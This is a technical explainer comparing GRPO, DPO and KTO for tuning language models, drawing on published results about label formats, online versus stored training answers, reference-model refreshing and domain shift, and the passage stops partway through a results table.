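Vojnovic and Yun's analysis is purely mathematical. It treats each answer as a single unit, ignores clipping, and describes where training could settle without showing that it gets there. For large groups with β at 0.04, the formula gives the better of two answers a final probability of at least 99.8%, as long as the reference model gave it a nonzero probability, however small. A real run can reach that level only if the answer appears in a sampled group. If the answer had a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, more than 99.99% of groups of 64 would not contain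 it and so would provide no reward signal.

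## What feedback does each method need, and can KTO match DPO on weaker labels?

GRPO needs prompts and a reward model or verifier that can score whatever the policy writes next, so it can't directly use a file of old, labelled answers. DPO and KTO learn from stored answers, but DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and KTO needs only one. A chatbot usually gives its user a single answer, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks suit KTO and not DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected such labels to be weaker than preferences and hoped that more data would make up for this. To their surprise, KTO did at least as well as DPO in their experiments without any extra data. Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to KTO.

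### Converting one kind of feedback into another

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 answers to 10,000 different prompts, and users liked 2,000 of them and disliked 8,000. KTO can train on all of these answers, but DPO can't train on any because it needs two answers to the same prompt. To use DPO, the company would have to generate a second answer to each prompt and get someone to compare the two. GRPO could use the prompts directly, but the labels only to train a reward model, which would then score the policy's new answers.

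Developers often have data in one format and want to use a method that takes another. Every conversion loses something:

| Conversion | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Pair into two binary labels | Which answers people compared, and so whether both were good or both bad |
| Ratings into binary labels by a threshold | Differences between answers on the same side of the threshold |
| Scores into best-against-worst pairs | The answers in between, the size of the gap and the general level |
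| Binary labels into pairs | Every prompt that lacks either a good or a bad answer |
| Stored labels into a reward model for GRPO | Whatever the reward model failed to learn from them |

Suppose careful raters would score two answers to prompt A 5 and 4 out of 5, and two answers to prompt B 2 and 1. Preference pairs record only which answer is better, so if a developer splits these pairs for KTO, the 4 gets a bad label and the 2 gets a good one. KTO measures each answer against the reference point, so it lowers the probability of the 4 and raises that of the 2, regardless of the other answer in the pair. DPO also lowers the probability of the 4, but only to open a gap between it and the 5. Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs this way themselves, but they call the assumption behind it naive and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

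If the developer has the ratings, a threshold of 3 labels both answers to A good and both answers to B bad. These labels are more accurate, but they lose the difference between the 5 and the 4, which a preference pair would keep. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme ratings more weight, so that a 5 counts for more than a 4. A threshold is also reliable only if all raters use the scale the same way, and one person's 3 may be another's 4.

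To create DPO data with an automatic scorer, a developer can have the policy generate several answers to a prompt, score them, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle two answers are discarded. DPO's loss also ignores the size of the score gap, so it treats the remaining pair the same way it would treat a pair with scores of 0.52 and 0.50.

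If a verifier scores each answer 0 or 1, a prompt with two right answers out of eight yields 12 right-wrong pairs for DPO, while a prompt with eight wrong answers yields none. GRPO also learns nothing from the second prompt, because its advantages are all zero. KTO could still train on it, since each wrong answer is a valid undesirable example. How much this would help is unclear, because lowering the probability of eight wrong answers doesn't indicate what a right one would be.

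### A preferred answer may still be a bad one

One can measure how often splitting pairs creates doubtful labels. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare answers to different prompts and choose the one that served its own prompt better. The study used summaries of Reddit posts and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. ChatGPT made about 50,000 comparisons, some between answers to the same prompt and some between answers to different prompts, and people made another 2,000.

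A preferred answer to one prompt failed to beat a rejected answer to another in 48% of comparisons, though it should nearly always win if "preferred" means good and "rejected" means bad. The rejected answer won 19% of all comparisons, and annotators called most of the other failures ties. Ordinary disagreement explains some of this. Bansal and colleagues found that human annotators agreed on 62% of comparisons across prompts for summaries and 69% for dialogue. Excluding ties, the preferred answer won about 73% of the time, which is no worse than one would expect at those rates of agreement. Disagreement is a weaker explanation for the ties. In more than a quarter of the comparisons, annotators saw no difference in quality between an answer that KTO would count as desirable and one that it would count as undesirable.

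Binary labels also hide differences between answers with the same label. One user in the dialogue data asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the rejected answer suggested dry skin and a bath. Another asked for a chili recipe, and the rejected answer was that the assistant had no cooking experience. KTO would treat both answers as equally undesirable, but the annotators readily preferred the first. They picked a winner in 71% of comparisons between two answers that had both won, or both lost, against another answer to the same prompt.

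Preference pairs also leave out these comparisons, because DPO only compares answers to the same prompt. Bansal and colleagues therefore built a variant of DPO, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), that accepts pairs of answers to different prompts. They used it to train Mistral-7B on an equal mix of comparisons within and across prompts. On summaries, JPO's win rate was 4.2 points higher than that of DPO trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

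### The first comparison of KTO and DPO

Because splitting pairs discards so much information, one would expect KTO to do worse than DPO on split pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on the same seven models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, that they had used to compare earlier losses. They combined three preference datasets, HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and SHP. They trained DPO on the pairs and KTO on the two halves of each pair as separate examples. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those that SFT would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

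When SFT came first, as it usually does, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models. The difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters (p < 0.01, after correcting for multiple comparisons) but not at 13 billion. There was no significant difference on the four Pythia models. These win rates support the paper's claim that KTO "matches or exceeds" DPO, but KTO's significant wins came only without SFT, which DPO is known to need.

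KTO's parity with DPO on the smaller models is also less impressive than it seems. In the earlier test of DPO and three other losses, training on preferences added virtually nothing to SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so KTO can match DPO at that size without improving much on SFT.

Answer length probably explains a good part of KTO's lead without SFT. DPO made the answers much longer, and the models rambled and invented entire conversations with an imaginary user, while KTO kept the average length about the same. A judge instructed to value conciseness would mark DPO down, and so would most readers. SFT didn't always fix the problem. When asked for shows like *Breaking Bad*, the 30-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT and DPO went on to write several more turns of the conversation, while the version with SFT and KTO named three shows and stopped. This single example was chosen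 for the paper, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

For the two larger Llama models, KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO. This was not true of any other method tested. With the paper's recommended settings for Llama-3 8B, leaving out SFT hardly changed KTO's scores on BBH and AlpacaEval 2, but it lowered the GSM8K score from 60.2 to 57.9.

### The 13.5-point gap

KTO's most striking win came in the experiment with Zephyr-β-SFT and UltraFeedback that also produced the ablations of its loss.

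| Benchmark | SFT model | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

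On GSM8K, KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points. Even if the test had only 200 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But DPO gained just one point over the SFT model on GSM8K and lost two on BBH, so the gap comes as much from DPO's failure to improve as from KTO's success. DPO was well ahead on TydiQA, and the two methods were nearly level on MMLU and HumanEval.

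In the last column, KTO trained on only one answer from each pair, either the preferred or the rejected one. With half the data, KTO still beat DPO on every benchmark except MMLU, including by 10 points on GSM8K. KTO may have benefited from more updates in the main comparison. Splitting n pairs gives 2n examples, so if a batch holds 32 pairs for DPO and 32 single answers for KTO, KTO makes twice as many updates in one pass through the data. With one answer per pair, both methods make the same number of updates, and KTO keeps most of its lead.

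The researchers repeated this test by training Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the dataset's own in 60.0% of comparisons. The KTO model's answers won 65.2% with all the data and 63.1% with one answer per prompt. The margin of error on each win rate is nearly 4 points, so all three could be equal.

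### Discarding most of the good answers

Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded increasing shares of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B, but kept all the undesirable ones. Discarding 90% would turn 10,000 pairs into 1,000 desirable answers and 10,000 undesirable ones. To compensate, they raised λ_D, the weight on each desirable answer, to 13.33, which gave the desirable answers a third more total weight than the undesirable ones. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs.

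This is good evidence that KTO doesn't need each good answer to be paired with a bad one. It is weaker evidence that KTO can work well with very few good answers, because it comes from one model, of a size at which DPO helped little. KTO does seem to need some bad answers to improve on SFT. When trained on good answers only, with β at 0.01, it averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, against 29.7 for SFT.

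Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from these experiments that KTO's success doesn't depend on its data coming from preference datasets. They removed the pairing, but an answer still counted as desirable because it had beaten another answer to the same prompt, even when KTO never trained on that other answer. Someone who rates a single answer by clicking a button makes a different judgement, which these experiments did not test.

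### Did the set-up favour KTO?

The researchers who ran these tests also invented KTO, so it matters whether their settings favored it. In most runs they trained every method with DPO's default learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They later advised that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, so the shared setting, if anything, put KTO at a disadvantage. For models of about 8 billion parameters, they recommend 0.000005 for KTO, compared with DPO's default of 0.0000005.

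DPO may not have had its best settings. The researchers report that a β of 0.1 worked best for DPO in most cases, but they took the learning rate and other settings from the original DPO paper, which used different models and data. Since DPO barely improved on the SFT model on UltraFeedback, a few runs at other learning rates would have been useful.

The researchers also had people judge the answers, which makes GPT-4's role as judge less of a worry. An outside annotation service compared answers from the two Mistral models with those in the OpenAssistant dataset, for 214 prompts that needed no specialist knowledge. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1%, a significant difference (p < 0.05). When GPT-4 judged the same two models, the difference was not significant. A bias in GPT-4 therefore can't explain KTO's lead on this dataset. However, individual people agreed with GPT-4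 only about two thirds of the time, and they never compared KTO's answers with DPO's directly.

### What other researchers found

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared KTO, DPO and two other methods on versions of Mistral-7B, again with UltraFeedback. When training started from an SFT model, KTO did best on dialogue and on every academic benchmark except MMLU, where DPO scored 59.9 and KTO 59.5. Without SFT, DPO scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench, a dialogue test that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 10, while KTO roughly equalled it. Both findings agree with the KTO paper.

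The methods were closer when Saeidi and colleagues started from Mistral's instruction-tuned model. KTO led on GSM8K by 38.3 to 33.6, and DPO led on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 68.2 to 67.0. Both scored 7.51 on MT-Bench. According to the paper's text, KTO surpassed the other methods there, but in its table KTO is level with DPO and behind IPO. The two methods were within a point of each other on the remaining benchmarks, except for a test of causal judgement, where KTO led by 2.1 points.

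The GSM8K gap recurs, at about a third of its original size. DPO again failed to help, as an SFT baseline from the same starting model scored 37.7. But this replication isn't very independent, because Saeidi and colleagues used an SFT model from the same Zephyr family as the one in the KTO paper, their preference data also came from UltraFeedback, and all the models descend from Mistral-7B. Their results show that the pattern doesn't depend on who runs the experiment, but they are much weaker evidence about other models and data.

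Bansal and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with DPO and KTO, using preferences collected from ChatGPT. On dialogue, JPO beat DPO by 3.3 points and KTO by 3.5, so DPO was 0.2 points ahead of KTO, which is a tie with 500 test prompts. ChatGPT also judged the results, which favors models that learned its preferences, but this should affect DPO and KTO equally.

The sharpest contrast with the KTO paper comes from mathematics. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, had each of three models write eight solutions to every problem in the MATH training set, then trained on the right and wrong solutions offline. A binary label loses nothing important here, since a solution's final answer is either right or wrong. These are the average scores on seven sets of maths problems:

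| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 40.79 | 47.85 | 46.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.73 | 45.58 | 46.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.66 | 29.32 |

DPO did better on two models and KTO on one. Neither method changed Llama much. Both improved Qwen3-4B-Base the most. On that model, KTO scored higher on GSM8K (86.5 to 85.1), but DPO scored higher on all six harder sets, including competition problems, so a lead on GSM8K is a poor guide to which method is better at mathematics in general.

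Oh and colleagues have no stake in DPO or KTO, since they designed a third method, which beat both on average for all three models. They also report tuning the hyperparameters of every method they compared. Their study is therefore a fairer comparison of the two than the original one, but the gaps of 0.3 to 1.6 points are too small to establish a winner.

DPO gained 9 points here but almost nothing on GSM8K in the KTO paper, and one likely reason is the difference in training data. Oh and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect solutions that the model itself had written, while UltraFeedback contains general chat, where the preferred answer may have won for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation, that KTO works better with noisy preferences and DPO with clean ones. The Qwen3 result fits this explanation, but the Qwen2.5-Math result doesn't.

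The independent results suggest that KTO performs about as well as DPO when trained on the same answers without pairing them. KTO has an advantage when the model has had no SFT, and perhaps on GSM8K for models like Zephyr. None of these studies supports a general 13-point advantage for KTO in mathematical reasoning.

More data may not make up for weaker labels. Saeidi and colleagues found that every method did best on MT-Bench with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, out of some 63,000 available. In Bansal and colleagues' summarisation test, JPO's win rate changed by less than a point between 4,000 and 9,000 comparisons. If a few thousand examples are enough, a company with a million clicks has less of an advantage than it seems. But larger models or a wider range of tasks may need more examples, and a larger pool would at least let a developer choose better ones.

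### Labels that never came from pairs

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, used KTO to train on examples that didn't naturally come in pairs. They had Qwen3-8B answer trivia and science questions with its reasoning mode on and off, and checked the answers against the correct ones by exact match. When only one mode got a question right, they used the reasoning mode's output as an example, labeling it desirable if it was right and undesirable if it was wrong. This produced 4,830 desirable examples and 2,143 undesirable ones, each for a different question.

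On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B improved from 34.1% to 35.5% with KTO and to 34.4% with SFT. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 29.9% to 29.2% with KTO and to 28.5% with SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 2.9% to 8.5% with KTO and to 10.9% with SFT. KTO can evidently learn from unpaired and unbalanced labels, but its gains were small on models that were already competent, and SFT worked better on the weakest one. Wang and colleagues compared KTO with SFT and with their own extension of KTO, so these figures don't show whether DPO would have done better with extra answers.

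Clicks from real users would add a complication that is absent from all these datasets, because whether a user likes an answer depends on how hard the prompt was as well as on how well the model handled it. Suppose users dislike 80% of a chatbot's answers about tax and only 20% of its recipes. KTO would then mostly push down tax answers and push up recipes, even if the tax answers were the best the model could give. In a preference dataset, every prompt has one answer to push up and one to push down, so difficulty cancels out. Keeping only one answer from each pair presumably leaves a similar balance of preferred and rejected answers for every kind of prompt.

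GRPO adjusts for a prompt's difficulty by subtracting the average score of the answers to that prompt from each answer's score. KTO has no equivalent adjustment. Its reference point measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which is unrelated to how often users like answers to a given kind of question. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct only the overall ratio of good to bad examples. A developer could set separate weights for tax and recipe questions, but would first have to sort the prompts by topic or difficulty.

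## Does GRPO's advantage come from its loss or from online sampling?

Most of GRPO's advantage seems to come from training online, meaning on answers the model generates during training. GRPO usually trains this way, while DPO and KTO usually train on stored answers, so a better result for GRPO could come from its loss, the fresh answers or both. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by running DPO and KTO online and GRPO offline. In their experiments, online DPO does about as well as GRPO.

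### The same loss with fresher answers

The most direct test comes from Meta. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the weights used to generate answers. DPO is fully online when s is 1, semi-online when s is larger, and offline when s is infinite, because the starting model then generates all the answers. Even the offline version therefore trains on the model's own answers, though these become more outdated as training proceeds.

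For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the correct one. DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer per problem, picked at random, while GRPO trained on groups of eight answers. Both methods skipped problems whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
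| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500. The other four versions are too close to rank, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points on that test. Those errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, so they don't include variation between training runs. The answers also didn't have to be very fresh, since DPO did as well when the copy of the model generating them was replaced every 100 steps (s = 100) as when it was fully online. With 64 problems in a batch, each copy generated answers for 6,400 problems.

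The other task was following instructions, using 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst answer to each prompt. The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on ArenaHard, a similar benchmark, each with two judge models. (The column headings in the paper's main table appear to be out of order. The ones here agree with a later table that repeats some of the scores.)

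| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

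The gap between offline and online DPO is much larger here, at 12 to 30 points. GRPO trails online DPO in three columns and leads in the fourth. The size of the gains depends heavily on the judge. Online DPO improved on the starting model by 56 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, but by 31 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o judging, the trained 8-billion-parameter model also beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 62.8 to 43.5. It remained well behind the larger model on Math500, so some of the gain is probably in style.

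The maths comparison changed two things at once, so fresh answers may not explain all of the difference in results. In the online and semi-online runs, the researchers updated DPO's reference model along with the model that wrote the answers, but in the offline run they kept the original reference model. The instruction-following runs avoid this problem because they all used the original reference model for DPO.

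The version of GRPO matters too. Lanchantin and colleagues made one update per batch and didn't divide by answer length or by the standard deviation, so they tested something close to Dr. GRPO. They also used a single starting model for all their runs. Still, GRPO never beat online DPO by a wide margin, which it should have done in at least one comparison if its loss had a large advantage of its own.

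The source of the reward mattered more than the choice between these losses. Online DPO on the chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on maths alone barely improved instruction following. Mixing both kinds of prompt in each batch gave scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, close to or above the results of training on each task separately.

### Keeping online DPO stable

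Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly with online DPO, so they made several changes to prevent it.

In the maths experiments, the reference model was refreshed during training. Without this, answers became extremely short and accuracy fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were right more often than its long ones, so the preferred answers tended to be short, and the policy learned to write short answers rather than correct ones. Epsilon in Adam, the usual optimiser, was also raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus epsilon. When gradients are nearly zero, a tiny epsilon lets Adam scale them up into full-sized steps, so the model keeps updating on what is mostly noise. A larger epsilon limits this but slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset.

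On the chat prompts, the opposite problem appeared. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and the policy learned to write them. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint with the best reward after adjusting for length. An interval of 100 updates (s = 100), which had worked well on maths, was too unstable here. The dataset was so small that 32 updates covered it, so the policy would have trained on the same old answers three times.

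On maths, the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities fell sharply in every online and semi-online run, whether the run used DPO's loss or GRPO's. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably prevent this drop in variety. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but its entropy was measured on answers from the starting model, which would have missed a change in the policy.

### GRPO with two answers

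The two losses are nearly the same in one setting, which makes the results less surprising. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that, in a paper called *It Takes Two*, GRPO with two answers per prompt matched GRPO with 16. According to the guide, GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between right and wrong answers, so it needs only one of each.

If one of the two answers is right, the advantages are +1 and −1. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the update is

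½ · [∇log π(right) − ∇log π(wrong)]

For the same two answers, DPO's update has the same bracketed term as GRPO's, multiplied by β · σ(−margin) instead of ½, so both move the policy in the same direction. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO's multiplier is 0.05, a tenth of GRPO's. A higher learning rate would remove that difference.

GRPO also resembles DPO when groups are larger. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update is a positively weighted average of the same pairwise directions that DPO uses. GRPO averages over all the right-wrong pairs in a group and multiplies the result by the group's standard deviation, which Bay and Yearick found sets the strength of the update. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar contrast with clipping included.

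DPO and GRPO differ, however, in how they weight each pair. DPO's multiplier shrinks as the policy separates the two answers more widely than the reference model did, falling from 0.05 to 0.0047 at a margin of 3. GRPO's multiplier for a mixed pair is always ½, however much the policy has already learned. GRPO slows down because the policy stops writing wrong answers, which makes mixed groups rare. This works only with fresh samples. On a stored pair, the advantages would never shrink, so GRPO would depend on clipping and the KL penalty to limit its updates.

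With groups of two, GRPO also stops giving extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Every mixed pair (one success and one failure) has a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the update for every prompt. The average update then just raises the success rate, as in Dr. GRPO.

According to the guide, two answers per prompt work best when the policy succeeds 30% to 70% of the time, because on harder prompts both will usually be wrong. At a success rate of 5%, about 90% of pairs contain no contrast between right and wrong answers, compared with 44% of groups of 16. But a group of 16 requires eight times as many answers as a pair. If those 16 answers were split into pairs across eight prompts of the same difficulty, at least one pair would be mixed 55% of the time, compared with 56% for a single group of 16. Small groups therefore waste less than they seem to, provided the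 developer has plenty of prompts.

Other experiments only partly support groups of two. Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO scored 55.7 on Math500 with four answers per problem, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve, so going beyond eight didn't help, but four was probably too few. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* tried groups of two, four and eight on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that training fluctuated more with smaller groups. A stronger KL penalty can steady training but reduces exploration.

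### DPO with a whole group

Just as GRPO with two answers resembles DPO, DPO can be extended to a whole group. Group-wise DPO pairs every right answer with every wrong one and averages the DPO loss over all the pairs. With two right and six wrong answers at the start of training, the gradient pushes each right answer up with weight 0.25 and each wrong one down with weight 0.083, before multiplying by β. GRPO's advantages for the same group are +1.73 and −0.58, which have the same 3 to 1 ratio in size.

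Lanchantin and colleagues tried this on maths and saw no substantial change compared with using one random pair. Adding GRPO's loss made no difference either. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) found instead that several group-wise losses did consistently better than single-pair DPO. For the offline experiments, a reward model ranked answers from several models, and the researchers trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on the top eight and bottom eight answers to each prompt. Online, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems and grouped its answers by whether they were right.

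The two studies also disagree about adding an SFT term on the preferred answers. Leng and colleagues consider it critical because group-wise training could collapse without it. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit, which they attribute to the probability of preferred answers hardly falling in their runs. That may explain why the studies disagree about the SFT term, but their disagreement about groups remains open, since both trained online on maths. They used different models, and Leng and colleagues also divided the log ratios by answer length. Either difference could matter. Using a larger group is worth trying if the developer has already sampled and scored the answers, because it requires no extra generation, but it hasn't been shown to explain GRPO's success.

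### Can stored answers do as well?

Lanchantin and colleagues did not run GRPO offline, but Liu and colleagues did in *Humanline*, the follow-up to KTO. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with all three losses, using both stored and fresh answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and scored both sets with the same reward model. For offline GRPO, they treated each stored preference pair as a group of two.

They also tested a modification of each loss, which they call its humanline variant. It makes two changes. Every k updates, the reference model receives the policy's weights from just before the latest update. And if the policy has made a token less than 0.22 times or more than 4.48 times as likely as the reference model does, that token's ratio is capped before it enters the loss, which removes its gradient. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

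| Loss | Stored answers | Stored, humanline | Fresh answers | Fresh, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

GRPO did worst when trained on stored answers and tied with DPO when trained on fresh ones. This one experiment clearly points to online sampling as the source of GRPO's advantage, because moving from stored to fresh answers added 5 to 10 points, while changing the loss made a difference of at most 2.6 points with either kind of answer. The tie is expected from the algebra of pairs, since the online GRPO runs also used groups of two, the best and worst of eight sampled answers. Using all eight might have helped GRPO, but would have given it more data than the other methods.

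The policy generated a new batch of answers only about every 32 updates, so most updates used answers from an earlier version of the policy. Liu and colleagues found that sampling at every update was slower and no better. They also loaded a new reference model with each batch, so online training changed the reference model as well as the answers, as it did in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs.

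In the humanline experiments, all three losses matched their online versions when trained on stored answers. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model during training, and capping the ratios closed the rest of the gap. The old reference model may therefore have hurt the original offline runs as much as the old answers did.

The formulas suggest a reason. With a fixed reference model, DPO's margin on a well-learned pair might reach 3, giving the pair a weight of 0.047. If the reference model is only one update old, the log ratios reflect only that update. If the update changed them by +0.5 and −0.5, then with β at 0.1 the margin would be 0.1 and the weight 0.475, about ten times as large. DPO therefore keeps learning from every pair at nearly full strength, much as GRPO does from a mixed group. KTO's examples likewise stay near the reference point, where its gradient is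 strongest. This makes the three losses more alike, which fits their similar scores. However, nothing now ties the policy to the original model, and training can become unstable.

The claim that stored data can match online results has limits, some of which Liu and colleagues stress themselves. They trained the larger Gemma2-27B-Instruct with DPO on two sets of stored answers:

| DPO version | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
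|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Answers from Llama3-8B | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| Answers from Llama3-8B, humanline | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Answers from Gemma2-9B | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Answers from Gemma2-9B, humanline | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |

The humanline variant reached the online score only with answers from the related Gemma model. Ordinary DPO with better answers performed about as well as humanline DPO with worse answers. Liu and colleagues suggest checking how probable the stored answers are under the starting model. In their data, the least probable quarter gave clearly worse results than the rest.

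The match also depends on controlling for answer length. In plain win rates, the online Gemma model was ahead by 13 points. For KTO on Llama, adding humanline to training on stored answers raised the plain win rate only from 14.1 to 14.7, while online training reached 19.5. Humanline KTO's answers were shorter, which raises its length-controlled win rate. Whether the models are equally good depends on how much a user minds long answers.

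For maths, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on answers the policy generated during training, rather than on a fixed dataset. Instead of sampling at every update, they sampled 64 times as many answers every 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse this way than with sampling at every update. Humanline GRPO caught up with online GRPO within 1,000 updates, and after 1,600 both solved 59.3% of MATH500 problems. The team had to limit refreshes of the reference model to every 12 to 24 updates, because refreshing it at every update made training collapse.

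The choice of loss may affect how well training tolerates old answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, DPO tolerated answers up to 100 updates old. Unmodified GRPO suffered at 64 on similar problems. GRPO's clipping depends on how far the policy has moved from the model that wrote the answers, so old answers have little further effect on a policy that has moved a long way. The models and settings differed too much for a firm conclusion, but semi-online training looks easier with DPO.

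### Is the explanation psychological?

Liu and colleagues derived their changes from prospect theory, and in particular from the weighting function that KTO leaves out. Their argument begins with the claim that training should maximise the value that people perceive in a model's answers. People overweight rare, extreme outcomes, so the distribution of answers they perceive differs from the true one. If training draws its examples from a distribution Q and people perceive a distribution ω, then

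difference in expected value ≤ V · √(2 · KL(ω ‖ Q))

where V is the largest absolute value that any answer can have. If V is 1 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, for example, the two expected values differ by at most 0.2. Liu and colleagues assume that people's perceptions roughly follow what the current policy produces. Fresh answers then come from a distribution closer to ω than stored answers do, which would explain why online training works better.

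To choose examples in proportion to their perceived probability, they reject a token when the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model falls below a random threshold. The threshold's distribution depends on γ, which measures how strongly people distort probabilities. They then prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of a more general version of this procedure, so on this account clipping works partly because it imitates a human bias.

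The proof shows only that clipping is compatible with a perceptual bias, not that the human bias is a better guide to clipping than any other. In the limit, the random thresholds become two fixed numbers, and the parameters are chosen so that these equal GRPO's 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The same steps could produce other limits with other parameters. The human γ, which lies between 0 and 1, plays no part in the result, because the parameters that replace it grow without bound.

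The experiments don't test the psychology either. They didn't measure how people perceive a model's answers, and GPT-4.1 rather than people judged the chat models. The limits of 0.22 and 4.48 came from tuning, and four other ranges gave win rates within about 2.3 points of the best one, with a standard error of 1.3. Refreshing the reference model had the larger effect, but the paper gives only a loose psychological motive for it, that people's standards move as the model improves. The random version of the procedure, which is closer to the theory, did no better than plain clipping.

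The maths result is the hardest to explain with a theory of human perception, because a program decides whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues reply that reasoning still takes place in human language. A simpler explanation is that an up-to-date reference model and a limit on abrupt changes make old data more usable, whether a person or a program judges the answers. The theory may have been a useful source of ideas, and the recipe deserves attention for its results. To support the perceptual explanation, an experiment would have to show that limits fitted to people's measured biases work better than equally tight limits set without using those measurements.

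### Three tasks and a change of domain

Developers often have preferences about one kind of prompt and want a model that does well on another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared DPO, KTO, GRPO and other methods in this situation in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from a source domain, then tested them on both that domain and a target domain. The domains were Reddit posts and news articles for summarization, questions about engineering and cooking for helpfulness, and requests about cybercrime and violence for safety.

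In these experiments, GRPO ran online with a reward model, while DPO and KTO ran offline. The results therefore describe the methods as people normally use them, but can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the sampling. The table below shows win rates for Llama's summaries against human-written references. The first two columns are for models with SFT and preference training on Reddit posts only.

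| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | News articles, after pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 78.5 |
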